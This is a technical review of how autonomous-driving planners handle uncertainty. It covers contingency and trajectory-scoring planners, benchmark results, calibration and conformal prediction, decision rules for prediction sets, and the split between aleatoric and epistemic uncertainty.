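*MARC* (2023) sets up contingency planning as a single optimisation over the shared part of the plan and all its branches. Each position must follow physically from the one before it, and every branch must respect the safety constraints. The parts are solved together because the best first move leaves a tolerable continuation in each future. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) requires the controls to be identical in all scenarios until the branching time, so that the planner cannot use information before the car has it.

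A planner that sets the branching time too early relies on information that has not arrived by then. If the car eases off for two seconds and the pedestrian still has not shown whether she will cross, the car has to stop in case she does. It then incurs a penalty of 25 whatever she does, which is worse than braking at once. Setting the branching time too late makes the car prepare for both futures longer than it needs to. *RACP*, which combines contingency planning with chance constraints, reduces this problem by updating the probabilities of the possible futures and replanning as the car drives. In its simulations, the branching time did not have to be exact, and a version that did not update these probabilities drove less efficiently.

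### Scoring the car's own trajectories

End-to-end planners often apply probabilities to the car's own movement instead. *VADv2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential example from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips and software for driving. The researchers argued that human driving has no single right answer. Behind a slow car, one driver follows and another overtakes, and a network trained to output a single trajectory may produce something in between.

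VADv2 chooses from a fixed set of 4,096 trajectories, each three seconds long in the 2026 version. To build the set, the researchers started with one trajectory from their driving recordings and repeatedly added whichever remaining one ended farthest from those already chosen. As the car drives, the network turns the camera images into a description of the road, the other vehicles and the traffic signals. It then compares each trajectory with that description to assign the trajectory a probability.

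Most of the training signal comes from imitation. At each moment in the recordings, the candidate closest to what the driver did counts as correct and all the others count as wrong. This is similar to how a language model learns to predict the next word. A second signal lowers the probability of any candidate that would have crossed the edge of the road or hit another road user, given where that road user went. The recordings for the main test, about three million frames, came from the automated driver built into the CARLA simulator.

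Chen and colleagues tested VADv2 in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions changed what happened next. Its driving score was 85.1 out of 100 on ten CARLA routes of about a kilometre each. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The best earlier system in the comparison, which also used lidar, scored 76.1, and VADv2's predecessor, VAD, scored 30.3. Jiang and colleagues explain that these tests followed the common practice of adding a rule-based wrapper to reduce infractions, though they also report that VADv2 drives stably without one.

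VADv2 produces a distribution over decisions and, in these tests, followed the most likely trajectory at each step. This differs from minimising expected loss. Suppose 40% of recorded drivers in a similar scene kept their speed, while 60% slowed down in three slightly different ways, with 20% choosing each. The most likely single trajectory is to keep the same speed, even though most drivers slowed. A finer set of candidate trajectories can make this worse by dividing the same behaviour among more of them. The collision penalty in training accounts for some of the consequences, but the final choice does not weigh the harm of a collision against the nuisance of a delay.

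Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the probabilistic output contributes by replacing it with a component that outputs one trajectory directly and keeping the rest of the system. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, the probabilistic version scored 90.6 in light traffic and the single-output version 89.4. In heavy traffic, with more than ten moving road users within 20 metres, the scores were 87.7 and 85.8. The probabilistic version scored higher at every traffic density, but by less than two points, and its own score fell by nearly three points as traffic became denser.

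### The planners of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare newer planners mainly on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, explain that NAVSIM scores one four-second trajectory per scene, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. In Bench2Drive, the planner instead drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to it, and its mistakes accumulate.

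In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) first increased an existing planner's set of candidate trajectories from 1,024 to 16,384. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose steadily from 85.0 to 87.4, but at 32,768 trajectories the graphics card ran out of memory. They then separated each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. By combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, SparseDriveV2 can choose among 262,144 trajectories. It first scores paths and speed profiles separately, which takes little compute, and then examines only the most promising combinations in detail.

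Diffusion planners generate new candidate trajectories for each scene by refining random noise in steps. According to *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), ordinary diffusion models often suffer from mode collapse, in which all the samples become nearly the same manoeuvre. DiffusionDrive, an earlier planner, avoids this by adding the noise to a set of typical trajectories, so that some samples start near a left turn and others near a stop. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports that DiffusionDrive needs only two refinement steps and can produce 45 plans a second, but that its plan scored zero in many scenes.

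*CoPlanner* (2025) combines diffusion with contingency planning. It samples several short first segments for all the road users, and several longer continuations of each. It then searches for a plan for the car that has a single first segment and works across that segment's continuations. This is closer to the pedestrian example than VADv2 is, because the samples describe what other people might do as well as what the car might do.

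The current leaders on NAVSIM combine generating trajectories with scoring them. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe DriveSTA, which proposes 64 trajectories, refines all of them by diffusion, and drives the one with the highest predicted score. Each recording contains only one driver's trajectory, so they created alternatives by bending that trajectory and changing its speed, then simulated each alternative against the recorded traffic. In more than half of the scenes, at least one alternative scored higher than the human driver.

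The highest scores on Bench2Drive come from other approaches. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 94.70 for TFv6, which learned by copying a rule-based driver that exists only in simulation. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.71 by adding separate skills, such as timing a merge, and a choice of controllers around a trained driving model called AutoMoT.

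| Planner | How it forms a plan | NAVSIM v1 | Bench2Drive | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | Scores 4,096 fixed trajectories | 89.3 | 76.15 | Jiang and colleagues |
| DiffusionDrive | Refines typical trajectories by diffusion | 88.1 | – | Rao and colleagues |
| SparseDriveV2 | Scores combinations of paths and speeds | 92.0 | 89.15 | Sun and colleagues |
| DriveSTA, larger training set | Refines and scores 64 proposals | 95.6 | – | Rao and colleagues |
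| TFv6 | Copies a rule-based simulated driver | – | 94.70 | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | Combines a driving model with separate skills | – | 97.71 | Huang and colleagues |

These scores show rapid progress, but the planners differ in their sensors, training data and size, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from weighing several futures. The gain of one to two points within VADv2 is better evidence, because only the output component changed. High scores on one benchmark may also transfer poorly to others. Huang and colleagues revised their skills using records of runs on Bench2Drive. On Longest6, a CARLA benchmark they had held back, AutoMoT scored 25 alone and 52 with the full system.

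Even with better perception, self-driving cars would still need better planning. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five planners, including a diffusion planner, that received the true state of the simulated scene instead of sensor data. The best scored 64.74 and completed only 36% of the routes successfully. Several planners that used sensor data did about as well.

### When every path looks dangerous

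A car that plans for every possibility can end up unable to move, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. If a pedestrian's walking speed across the road is uncertain by one metre per second in either direction, the region where she might be is eight metres wide after four seconds, enough to cover a two-lane road. If ten people are standing near a crossing and each has an independent 0.02 probability of stepping into the car's path, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. When the limit on collision probability is 0.01, no plan that drives past them at normal speed is acceptable, and the car may wait indefinitely if they stay there.

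Planners that score trajectories can freeze too. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes two variants of a planner called DrivoR whose internal scores often favoured standing still, so the car never set off. The researchers then selected trajectories by predicted progress alone, ignoring the scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The driving score rose from 0.5 to 11.6 for the variant that had data only on the car's own motion, and from 26.6 to 34.7 for the other. Both still drove poorly, but they improved because the car has to move to complete a route.

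It is less clear whether excess caution also holds back stronger planners. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners on both benchmarks and singled out SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. But they also say that the version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores counts slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress than VADv2 on NAVSIM, yet scored more than nine points below it on Bench2Drive. Something other than caution may explain much of SafeDrive's drop.

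Part of the freezing problem comes from assuming that other people will ignore the car. At a busy merge, a planner that predicts every driver will hold their speed may never find a gap, although in practice someone usually makes room. A predictor can instead take the car's plan as an input and forecast how others would respond. Ullrich and colleagues report that this makes the car more aggressive, while leaving the plan out of the forecasts makes it more passive. A car that expects others to yield will push in, which is dangerous if one of them doesn't. Researchers are therefore trying to work out predictions and plans together, so that each can change the other.

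This is hard to learn from recorded data because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, replayed traffic cannot show how people would have responded to a trajectory that the car did not drive. A plan that cuts in front of another car may look like a collision in the replay even though the real driver would have slowed. A plan may also look safe because the replayed driver makes room in response to something that the new plan has changed.

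### Computing time and the final choice

All these methods take time, and the car keeps moving while it plans. ChainFlow-VLA, the planner that DriveSTA builds on, takes about 1.3 seconds per plan on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. DriveSTA takes about 0.35 seconds, or five metres. Neither timing includes preparing the sensor data. A car can save time by planning less often. On the Longest6 benchmark, a car using ROSE-Drive made no new call to its driving model on over 71% of control steps. It used earlier plans and simpler controllers instead, and these controllers still monitored the road.

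The planner considers many candidates, but the car can drive only one. In one configuration of DriveSTA, the best of the 64 candidates scored 99.6 on average, while the one the planner chose scored 94.9. No planner could close the whole gap, because the best candidate is known only in hindsight, but these scores suggest that DriveSTA loses more points by choosing badly than by failing to generate a good option.

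A car that chooses a new plan at each moment may also swerve between options, for example if passing an obstacle on the left scores slightly higher now and passing on the right scores slightly higher a moment later. In tests on a harder part of NAVSIM, extra training data raised the overall score of a simpler version of DriveSTA from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the simulated continuations of the scenes. Contingency planning addresses this problem more directly, because the car drives only the shared first part of the plan, and the plan already contains the conditions for changing course.

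Some designs use more of the distribution than its most likely option. Jiang and colleagues suggest passing VADv2's few most likely trajectories to a rule-based filter, or switching to a conventional planner when no trajectory has a high probability. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, some of whom work at BMW, score each candidate speed separately for collisions, red lights and stop signs. Their planner discards any speed that fails a fixed threshold and then picks from the rest, for example the fastest or the one closest to what the passenger asked for. If no speed passes, the car brakes. Adding this to TFv6 lowered its Bench2Drive score from 94.70 to 92.30, a fairly small drop in exchange for letting the passenger request a speed.

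### What companies have disclosed

Much less is public about the planners in commercial cars. Jiang and colleagues ran VADv2 on real vehicles, and staff at Horizon Robotics, BMW and Bosch contributed to the research above, but companies may not use the published methods in their products. Waymo and Tesla have described the general architecture of their systems, including Waymo's separate trajectory checks and Tesla's move to an end-to-end design. Some of the most detailed public information about how Uber's test car predicted paths came from the investigation of a fatal crash.

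Those descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to classify the planners. They do not say how many futures the software considers for each road user, what losses or collision limits it applies, or how it chooses between two nearly equal plans. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell whether a Waymo car slowed beside a parked van because its software calculated a 2% chance that someone would step out, because it copies human drivers, who tend to slow there, or because it follows a rule about parked vans.

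## Can the probabilities be trusted on the road?

The planners described so far treat their probabilities as accurate. If a forecast puts the chance of a crossing at 0.2% when pedestrians in such scenes cross 2% of the time, the planner in the kerb example will keep its speed when it should slow down. Neural networks do not produce accurate probabilities by default, and *SUPER-AD* reports high calibration errors in end-to-end driving systems. Researchers have developed several ways to get better probabilities, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold on the road.

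### How a network reports uncertainty

Most image classification networks end by converting their scores into numbers that add up to 1. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) explains that these numbers can express aleatoric uncertainty. If half the blurred shapes of a certain kind in the training data were people, the network learns to output about 0.5 for them. Few networks express epistemic uncertainty. Training produces one set of weights, the network's adjustable numbers, but other sets that fit the training data equally well might give very different answers for an unfamiliar image.

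A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. To predict an outcome y from an input x, it averages the predictions of all possible weights w, giving each a share that depends mainly on how well it explains the training data D:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Of the common methods, dropout sampling needs the least computation. The software runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. This assumes that the networks with units switched off resemble the range of networks consistent with the data. Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, to the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples of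 the weights without assuming any such shape. It becomes accurate with enough samples but is slow.

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, for example from different random starting points. When the networks disagree, the data probably don't determine the answer. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. Ensembles also take more computation, since the car has to run every network.

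Evidential networks need only one pass. They output an amount of evidence for each answer as well as a probability. Evidence of 1 for "person" and 1 for "no person" gives a probability of 0.5, and so does evidence of 100 for each, but the first pair indicates that the probability has little support. The method relies on the network having learned to output low evidence for unfamiliar inputs, which is hard because the training data contain few such inputs.

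Conformal prediction can be added to any of these networks. It measures how wrong a network's predictions were on a separate set of examples, and uses those errors to set the width of the range of answers for future predictions.

### Measuring calibration error

To check calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a detector reports 100 objects, which fall into two bins. In the first bin, of 60 detections, the average confidence is 0.9 and 48 are correct, a gap of 0.1. In the second, of 40, the average confidence is 0.6 and 26 are correct, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

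Engineers check predicted positions for coverage, which is how often the true position falls inside the stated range. A 90% range should contain the true position nine times in ten.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) adapted these measures to 3D object detection, which had no unified benchmark for the quality of uncertainty estimates. It uses 25 bins and averages the results over object classes, so that rare classes count as much as cars. The score includes correct detections and false alarms but not missed objects, so a pedestrian whom the detector never reports does not affect it. The benchmark also excludes detections with a confidence below 0.05, a range that contains both the probability of 0.02 and the break-even point of 0.005 in the van example.

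### When the weather or the city changes

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of these methods in driving, reported in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They built end-to-end controllers that turned a small greyscale camera image into a steering angle, and trained them in the CARLA simulator in clear weather at noon. They then estimated the probability that each controller would stay within safe boundaries while entering a roundabout and taking the first exit.

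The statistical guarantee comes from a formula for the number of simulated runs n needed to estimate a probability to within θ, with at most a chance γ of a larger error:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

The tester needs 738 runs to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula holds however the controller works, but only if the runs resemble the driving the tester cares about.

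Only the dropout controller had a perfect safety score in the conditions it had trained on. Across other weather, it scored 0.87 excluding rain and 0.58 including it. Across all weather, the variational controller scored 0.91 and the Monte Carlo controller 0.77. Michelmore and colleagues thought that retraining the dropout controller in every kind of weather would probably restore its perfect score. That is plausible, but engineers can only retrain it for conditions they have anticipated.

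In another test, the researchers placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the variational controller scored 0.00 for safety. They then added a rule that slowed the car when fewer than 70% of the sampled networks agreed closely with the chosen steering angle, and braked when fewer than 60% did. The score rose to 0.90, and in familiar conditions the car still drove safely without ever stopping for help. The result shows that uncertainty can be a useful alarm even if nobody has checked its calibration. However, the researchers had first run the car without the rule to see how uncertainty changed near the obstacle, so the result is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has tested in advance.

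Around 2020, Bhatt and colleagues described ensembles as among the best methods available and, citing earlier work, wrote that they stayed calibrated when the data changed. Newer results from driving are less encouraging. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They then repeated the tests on copies with ten kinds of artificial corruption to the sensor data, each at three levels of severity.

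| Calibration error, in percentage points | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Dropout sampling | 9.5 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| One correction for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Separate correction for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Separate correction, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

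Dropout and ensembles did slightly worse than the uncorrected detector, partly because of a problem specific to detection. Each pass produces its own list of boxes, and the software must match boxes that describe the same object. In crowded scenes it often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The results therefore don't show that ensembles fail in general, but this weakness matters for self-driving cars because they need detectors that work in crowded scenes.

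Recalibration worked much better. In the version shown in the table, engineers replace each confidence with the share of detections at about that confidence that were correct in held-out recordings. The familiarity adjustment also measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of objects in the training data, and changes the correction accordingly. With separate corrections for each class, recalibration removed most of the error on clean data. On corrupted data, the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar, because the engineers had fitted the corrections to clean recordings. The familiarity adjustment reversed only a small part of this increase.

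Adjusting for familiarity helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error there was 10.1 points without correction, 5.1 with a separate correction for each class, and 3.6 with the familiarity adjustment.

Forecasts of where other road users will go have had less scrutiny. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, found that researchers rarely check whether the probabilities they attach to trajectories match how often those trajectories occur. It also found that prediction systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and, more dangerously, underestimate it in novel ones. *ControlledShifts* (2026) adds that learned predictors generally get worse when conditions change, and introduces a benchmark intended to give researchers a shared way to measure by how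 much, which they had lacked.

Smaller models can be better calibrated on narrow questions. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10 points, before any correction, for models that predict whether a driver will change lanes, and below 6 for one type. It suggests the errors are low because these models have much less capacity than standard deep networks. A car could use such models for particular manoeuvres, but they do not replace a full forecast of the scene.

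Even a rough estimate of uncertainty can improve driving a little. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a planner that generates 128 candidate trajectories at once. A simple safety rule based on the distribution of those trajectories raised the planner's driving score in simulation by 1.7%.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

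Conformal prediction provides a guarantee instead of exact probabilities. It produces a prediction set, a list or region of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Suppose an engineer wants to predict a pedestrian's position in two seconds and will accept an error rate of 5%. She takes 999 calibration scenes that the network did not train on and measures the distance between the predicted and true positions in each. She uses the 950th smallest distance as the cut-off. If it is 1.5 metres, every future prediction becomes a circle with that radius.

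The cut-off's rank is (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If the new scene is exchangeable with the calibration scenes, meaning that the order of the scenes carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places, the error is no larger than the cut-off. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, and for any distribution of errors, but a poor network produces larger sets.

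However, the 95% is an average over all scenes. If 90% of scenes are ordinary and 10% are hard, and the circles contain the pedestrian in 99% of the ordinary scenes but only 59% of the hard ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. The guarantee holds, but the circle misses the pedestrian in 41% of the hard scenes, where the guarantee matters most. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that sets of fixed size often understate uncertainty in hard cases and overstate it in easy ones.

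Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show how this can happen in real traffic. They took 49,787 trajectories of road users from nuScenes and predicted each position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. They then drew circles around the predictions, calibrated on vehicles going straight to contain 90% of the true positions. For turning vehicles, the circles contained only 66.9%. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, because the errors depended on how vehicles moved and not on the city. An engineer who tests only for a change of city could therefore miss the much larger problem with turning vehicles.

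A change in conditions can also make the sets too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated 90% sets on slow nuScenes traffic and found that they covered 99.8% of fast traffic, which mostly drives straight and is easier to predict. The paper concludes that coverage never falls below target when speed changes, but the conformal argument doesn't guarantee this. It also reports average coverage of 90.9% on five pedestrian scenes that the network had not trained on. Half of each new scene served as calibration data, so the test shows that recalibration on the spot works, but not that old calibration carries over.

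An engineer could calibrate separately for turning vehicles, but choosing the right cut-off would then depend on whether a vehicle will turn, which is part of what the car's system has to predict. Long and colleagues explain that an exact guarantee for every individual input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. Guarantees for a limited number of groups are possible, though each group needs enough calibration scenes of its own.

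Coverage also depends on which scenes happen to be chosen for calibration. Long and colleagues repeated the standard recipe 1,000 times with different random sets of 1,000 trajectories. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but it reached 90% in only 55% of the repetitions. Choosing a higher rank for the cut-off raised coverage to at least 90% in nearly every repetition, but increased the radius from 24 metres to between 26 and 27.

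A circle with a radius of 24 metres would cover a whole junction, and a car that had to avoid it would often be unable to move. The circle is this large mostly because the predictor was crude, with a median error of 9.4 metres. A better predictor would produce smaller circles. The published radii also apply to each moment separately, so the chance that a vehicle leaves its circle at some point during the six seconds is higher than 10%.

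Researchers can enlarge the sets in advance so that the guarantee still holds when conditions change. Long and colleagues used such methods to bring coverage for turning vehicles back above 90%, with radii of 30 to 37 metres instead of 20. But someone has to specify how large a change to expect, which requires already understanding much of the problem. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to motion planning and reports that coverage held under a range of simulated changes.

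The car's own behaviour can also invalidate the guarantee. If wider margins make a car drive more cautiously, other drivers may respond by cutting in, and the traffic around it will no longer resemble the scenes used for calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a correction for how new margins change behaviour in groups of interacting machines.

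### Choosing an action from a prediction set

People can read a prediction set as a shortlist, but a car needs a rule for acting on one. One rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is the best choice for someone who cares only about results in, say, the best 95% of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that the rule ignores the remaining 5% of cases, which could include every fatal crash.

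They assume that the true outcome lies in the set S with probability at least 1 − α and that nothing else is known. The highest possible expected loss of an action a is then

$$L_S(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \,\max\{0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\}$$

where ℓ_in is the worst loss inside the set and ℓ_out is the worst loss outside it. The car chooses the action for which this total is lowest.

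Wang and Dobriban tested the rule on still images from a driving dataset. An object detector estimated whether something was close ahead and whether a vehicle was close on each side. The car could keep going, stop, or move left or right. A collision carried a loss of 60. Stopping carried a loss of 6 if the way ahead was clear and 2 if it was blocked. Moving aside carried a loss of 5 if the way ahead was clear and 3 if it was blocked, plus 60 if it caused a collision.

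Suppose the prediction set contains two possibilities: either everything is clear or only the way ahead is blocked. With α at 0.05, the two rules give different results.

| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside the set | Wang and Dobriban's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Move left or right | 5 | 65 | 8 |

The rule based only on the possibilities in the set moves the car aside, because the sides are clear in both. Wang and Dobriban's rule stops the car, because a 5% chance of an unseen vehicle alongside outweighs a saving of one unit. It would stop the car at any error rate above about 1.7%.

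In Wang and Dobriban's test, the method of Kiyani and colleagues began to incur higher losses once the error rate rose above about 3%, while the new method stayed stable and caused fewer collisions. The new method also matched or beat every alternative on average loss, including one that trusted the calibrated probabilities and minimised expected loss directly. In a separate test on chest X-rays with ordinary losses, that simpler approach had the lowest average loss but made many more of the worst mistakes. When Wang and Dobriban multiplied most of the losses for mistreating a sick patient by ten, their method nearly matched the simpler approach's average loss and almost eliminated the worst mistakes.

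They call the driving test a toy, and it differs greatly from real driving because each image required one isolated choice that had no later consequences for the car. Their proof also assumes that the error rate holds for each kind of scene, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across scenes. In hard scenes where the true error rate is 41%, a rule that allows for 5% will underestimate the danger.

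The rule can also be too cautious. In the van example, a collision carries a loss of 1,000 and braking a loss of 5. If the prediction set contains only "nobody steps out" and α is 0.05, driving on has a total loss of 50 (0.05 × 1,000), so the car brakes. It would brake at every parked van, even on an empty street, unless α were below 0.005. Coverage of 95% is too low for this decision, and higher coverage requires evidence about much rarer errors.

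### Checking very small probabilities

The probability of going N scenes without a failure is (1 − p)^N, where p is the failure rate. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/N. To show that failures occur in no more than one in 10,000 scenes, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 comparable scenes without a failure. If there is one failure, she needs about 47,000.

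Even 30,000 scenes may be too few. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, they will contain three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. A correct forecast would usually fail the test, so the engineer needs either far more scenes or a true rate well below the one she wants to demonstrate.

The scenes also have to be comparable. A company may have millions of recordings but only 300 of parked vans on wet nights. If nobody stepped out in any of those 300, the upper limit on the probability that someone will is 1%, twice the level at which the car in the van example should brake. The 49,787 trajectories that Long and colleagues used would be just enough to test a 1-in-10,000 claim about traffic in general if they were independent. But many come from the same moments on the same streets, so they contain less information than the same number of independent trajectories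 would.

Such mistakes barely change the standard calibration error. Suppose a detector outputs a probability of 0.0001 for 1% of scenes, but the true frequency in those scenes is 0.01. This adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the calibration error. But with the losses from the van example, the car computes an expected loss of 0.1 for driving on when the true value is 10, so it continues when it should brake.

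Conformal prediction still needs data. With n calibration scenes, the lowest error rate it can guarantee with a finite cut-off is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 scenes. With that minimum, the cut-off is the largest error among them.

Simulation can supply the large number of runs needed to estimate these probabilities. Michelmore and colleagues' formula requires 184 million runs to estimate any probability to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence. That formula allows for probabilities near one half, which are the hardest to estimate, so a test that expects no failures needs far fewer runs. However, the simulator's designers decide how often a simulated pedestrian steps out, so the runs can show how the car responds to pedestrians but not how often they step out on a real street.

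### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

An engineer who sees a probability of 0.5 would like to know whether more training data would help. In 2016, Gal proposed a now-popular formula that divides total uncertainty into two parts. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes/no question is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The average entropy of the predictions from the individual networks in an ensemble is supposed to be the aleatoric part. The rest, which comes from disagreement between the networks, is supposed to be the epistemic part.

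If two networks both output 0.5 for "person", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and the total stay the same, but about 0.47 bits count as aleatoric and 0.53 as epistemic. A planner that only has to choose an immediate action will do the same thing in both cases, because expected loss depends only on the average probability. The difference matters for later decisions, such as whether to collect more images of similar shapes.

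Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the formula's two parts describe the networks as they are now, and only estimate, sometimes very poorly, how uncertainty would fall with training on more data. Two networks may agree on 0.5 because both lack the same data. The researchers accept that the disagreement term can still help engineers choose which data to collect.

In practice, the formula also doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* cites tests in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did, although unfamiliarity is supposed to be epistemic. Epistemic estimates also predicted disagreement among human labellers just as well as aleatoric estimates did, although such disagreement is supposed to be aleatoric. If the two numbers rise and fall together, an engineer cannot use them to choose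 between a better sensor and more training data.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that the formula's estimates underperform, but it gives more reason to think the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. In its tests, a method that measures how far an input lies from the training data responded to unfamiliar images and showed no relationship with disagreement among labellers. Combining it with a method that responds only to ambiguity might give engineers two separate measurements, which would answer the practical complaint. However, the benchmark found no outstanding method for measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

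Others object to the definitions themselves. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that although a coin toss is usually considered aleatoric, someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. On this view, the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what a model includes. Similarly, a camera across the street could show who is behind the van.

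*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither description. Suppose a new temporary sign means either "stop" or "give way", and the car's recordings never show which. The sign's meaning is not random, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric. More recordings of the same kind would not reduce it either, but checking the traffic regulations would remove it.

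The defence of the split is mainly practical. Bhatt and colleagues recommend it because engineers can use high epistemic uncertainty to find situations with too little training data, and high aleatoric uncertainty to find faults in how they collect data. They also note that a different data source, such as a more reliable medical test, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which concedes part of the critics' argument. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes keeping the idea of reducible uncertainty but always stating which resource would reduce it. A car company, for example, could estimate separately how much uncertainty another million recordings, a larger network or an extra sensor would remove.

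## Does a distribution over decisions explain the decision?

Suppose a car's probabilities are accurate and it brakes beside a parked van. A passenger who asks for an explanation may want to know why the car braked, why it didn't continue, or what would have made it continue. After a crash, investigators would ask the same questions in more detail. They could learn how strongly the system favoured braking and what else it considered from a distribution over decisions such as "brake 70%, continue 30%". But they couldn't answer those questions from it, because it contains no information about the van, the person who might be behind it, or the harm of a collision.

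### Three meanings of "brake 70%"

It isn't clear what the 70% measures. It could be the chance that braking is the best action, but that depends on what "best" means. With the losses in the van example, braking has the better outcome only if somebody steps out, which has a probability of 0.02, but given that probability it certainly has the lower expected loss, so neither meaning gives 70%. The figure would make sense if the planner's estimates were uncertain, for example if seven of the ten networks in an ensemble estimated the probability of a pedestrian stepping out to be above the break-even point of 0.005.

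The 70% could instead be the share of human drivers who braked in recordings of similar situations. Planners that score trajectories, such as VADv2, learn mostly from recorded human driving. The score would be the same whether the other 30% of drivers carried on because they could see that nobody was behind the van or because they were careless.

The probability of braking could also be how often the system itself brakes, if it chooses at random. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from 2026, draws a trajectory at random, so a different random seed can produce a different plan. Developers can change such frequencies without retraining the model, for example by adjusting the temperature, T, a setting in many generative models. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. NVIDIA's code for generating high-level decisions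 such as "yield" or "stop" uses a temperature of 0.6, which would turn a 70/30 split into about 80/20.

Statisticians disagree about whether a probability is a degree of belief or a long-run frequency. Bhatt and colleagues write that the two convey similar information in practice and that users can almost always treat them interchangeably. But the possible meanings of a 70/30 split between actions are not interchangeable. At the van, braking could have a 2% chance of turning out best even if nine in ten recorded drivers had braked and a planner that minimises expected loss would brake every time.

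### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless argue for showing people a model's uncertainty. They want people to understand, improve and contest its predictions, and observe that researchers have mostly pursued this by generating reasons for the predictions. Reasons alone may not reveal whether the model is wrong or lacks the information needed for the task. In their example, a model predicts "no cancer" for two patients, with much higher confidence for the first, and a doctor who saw only the predictions would miss the difference.

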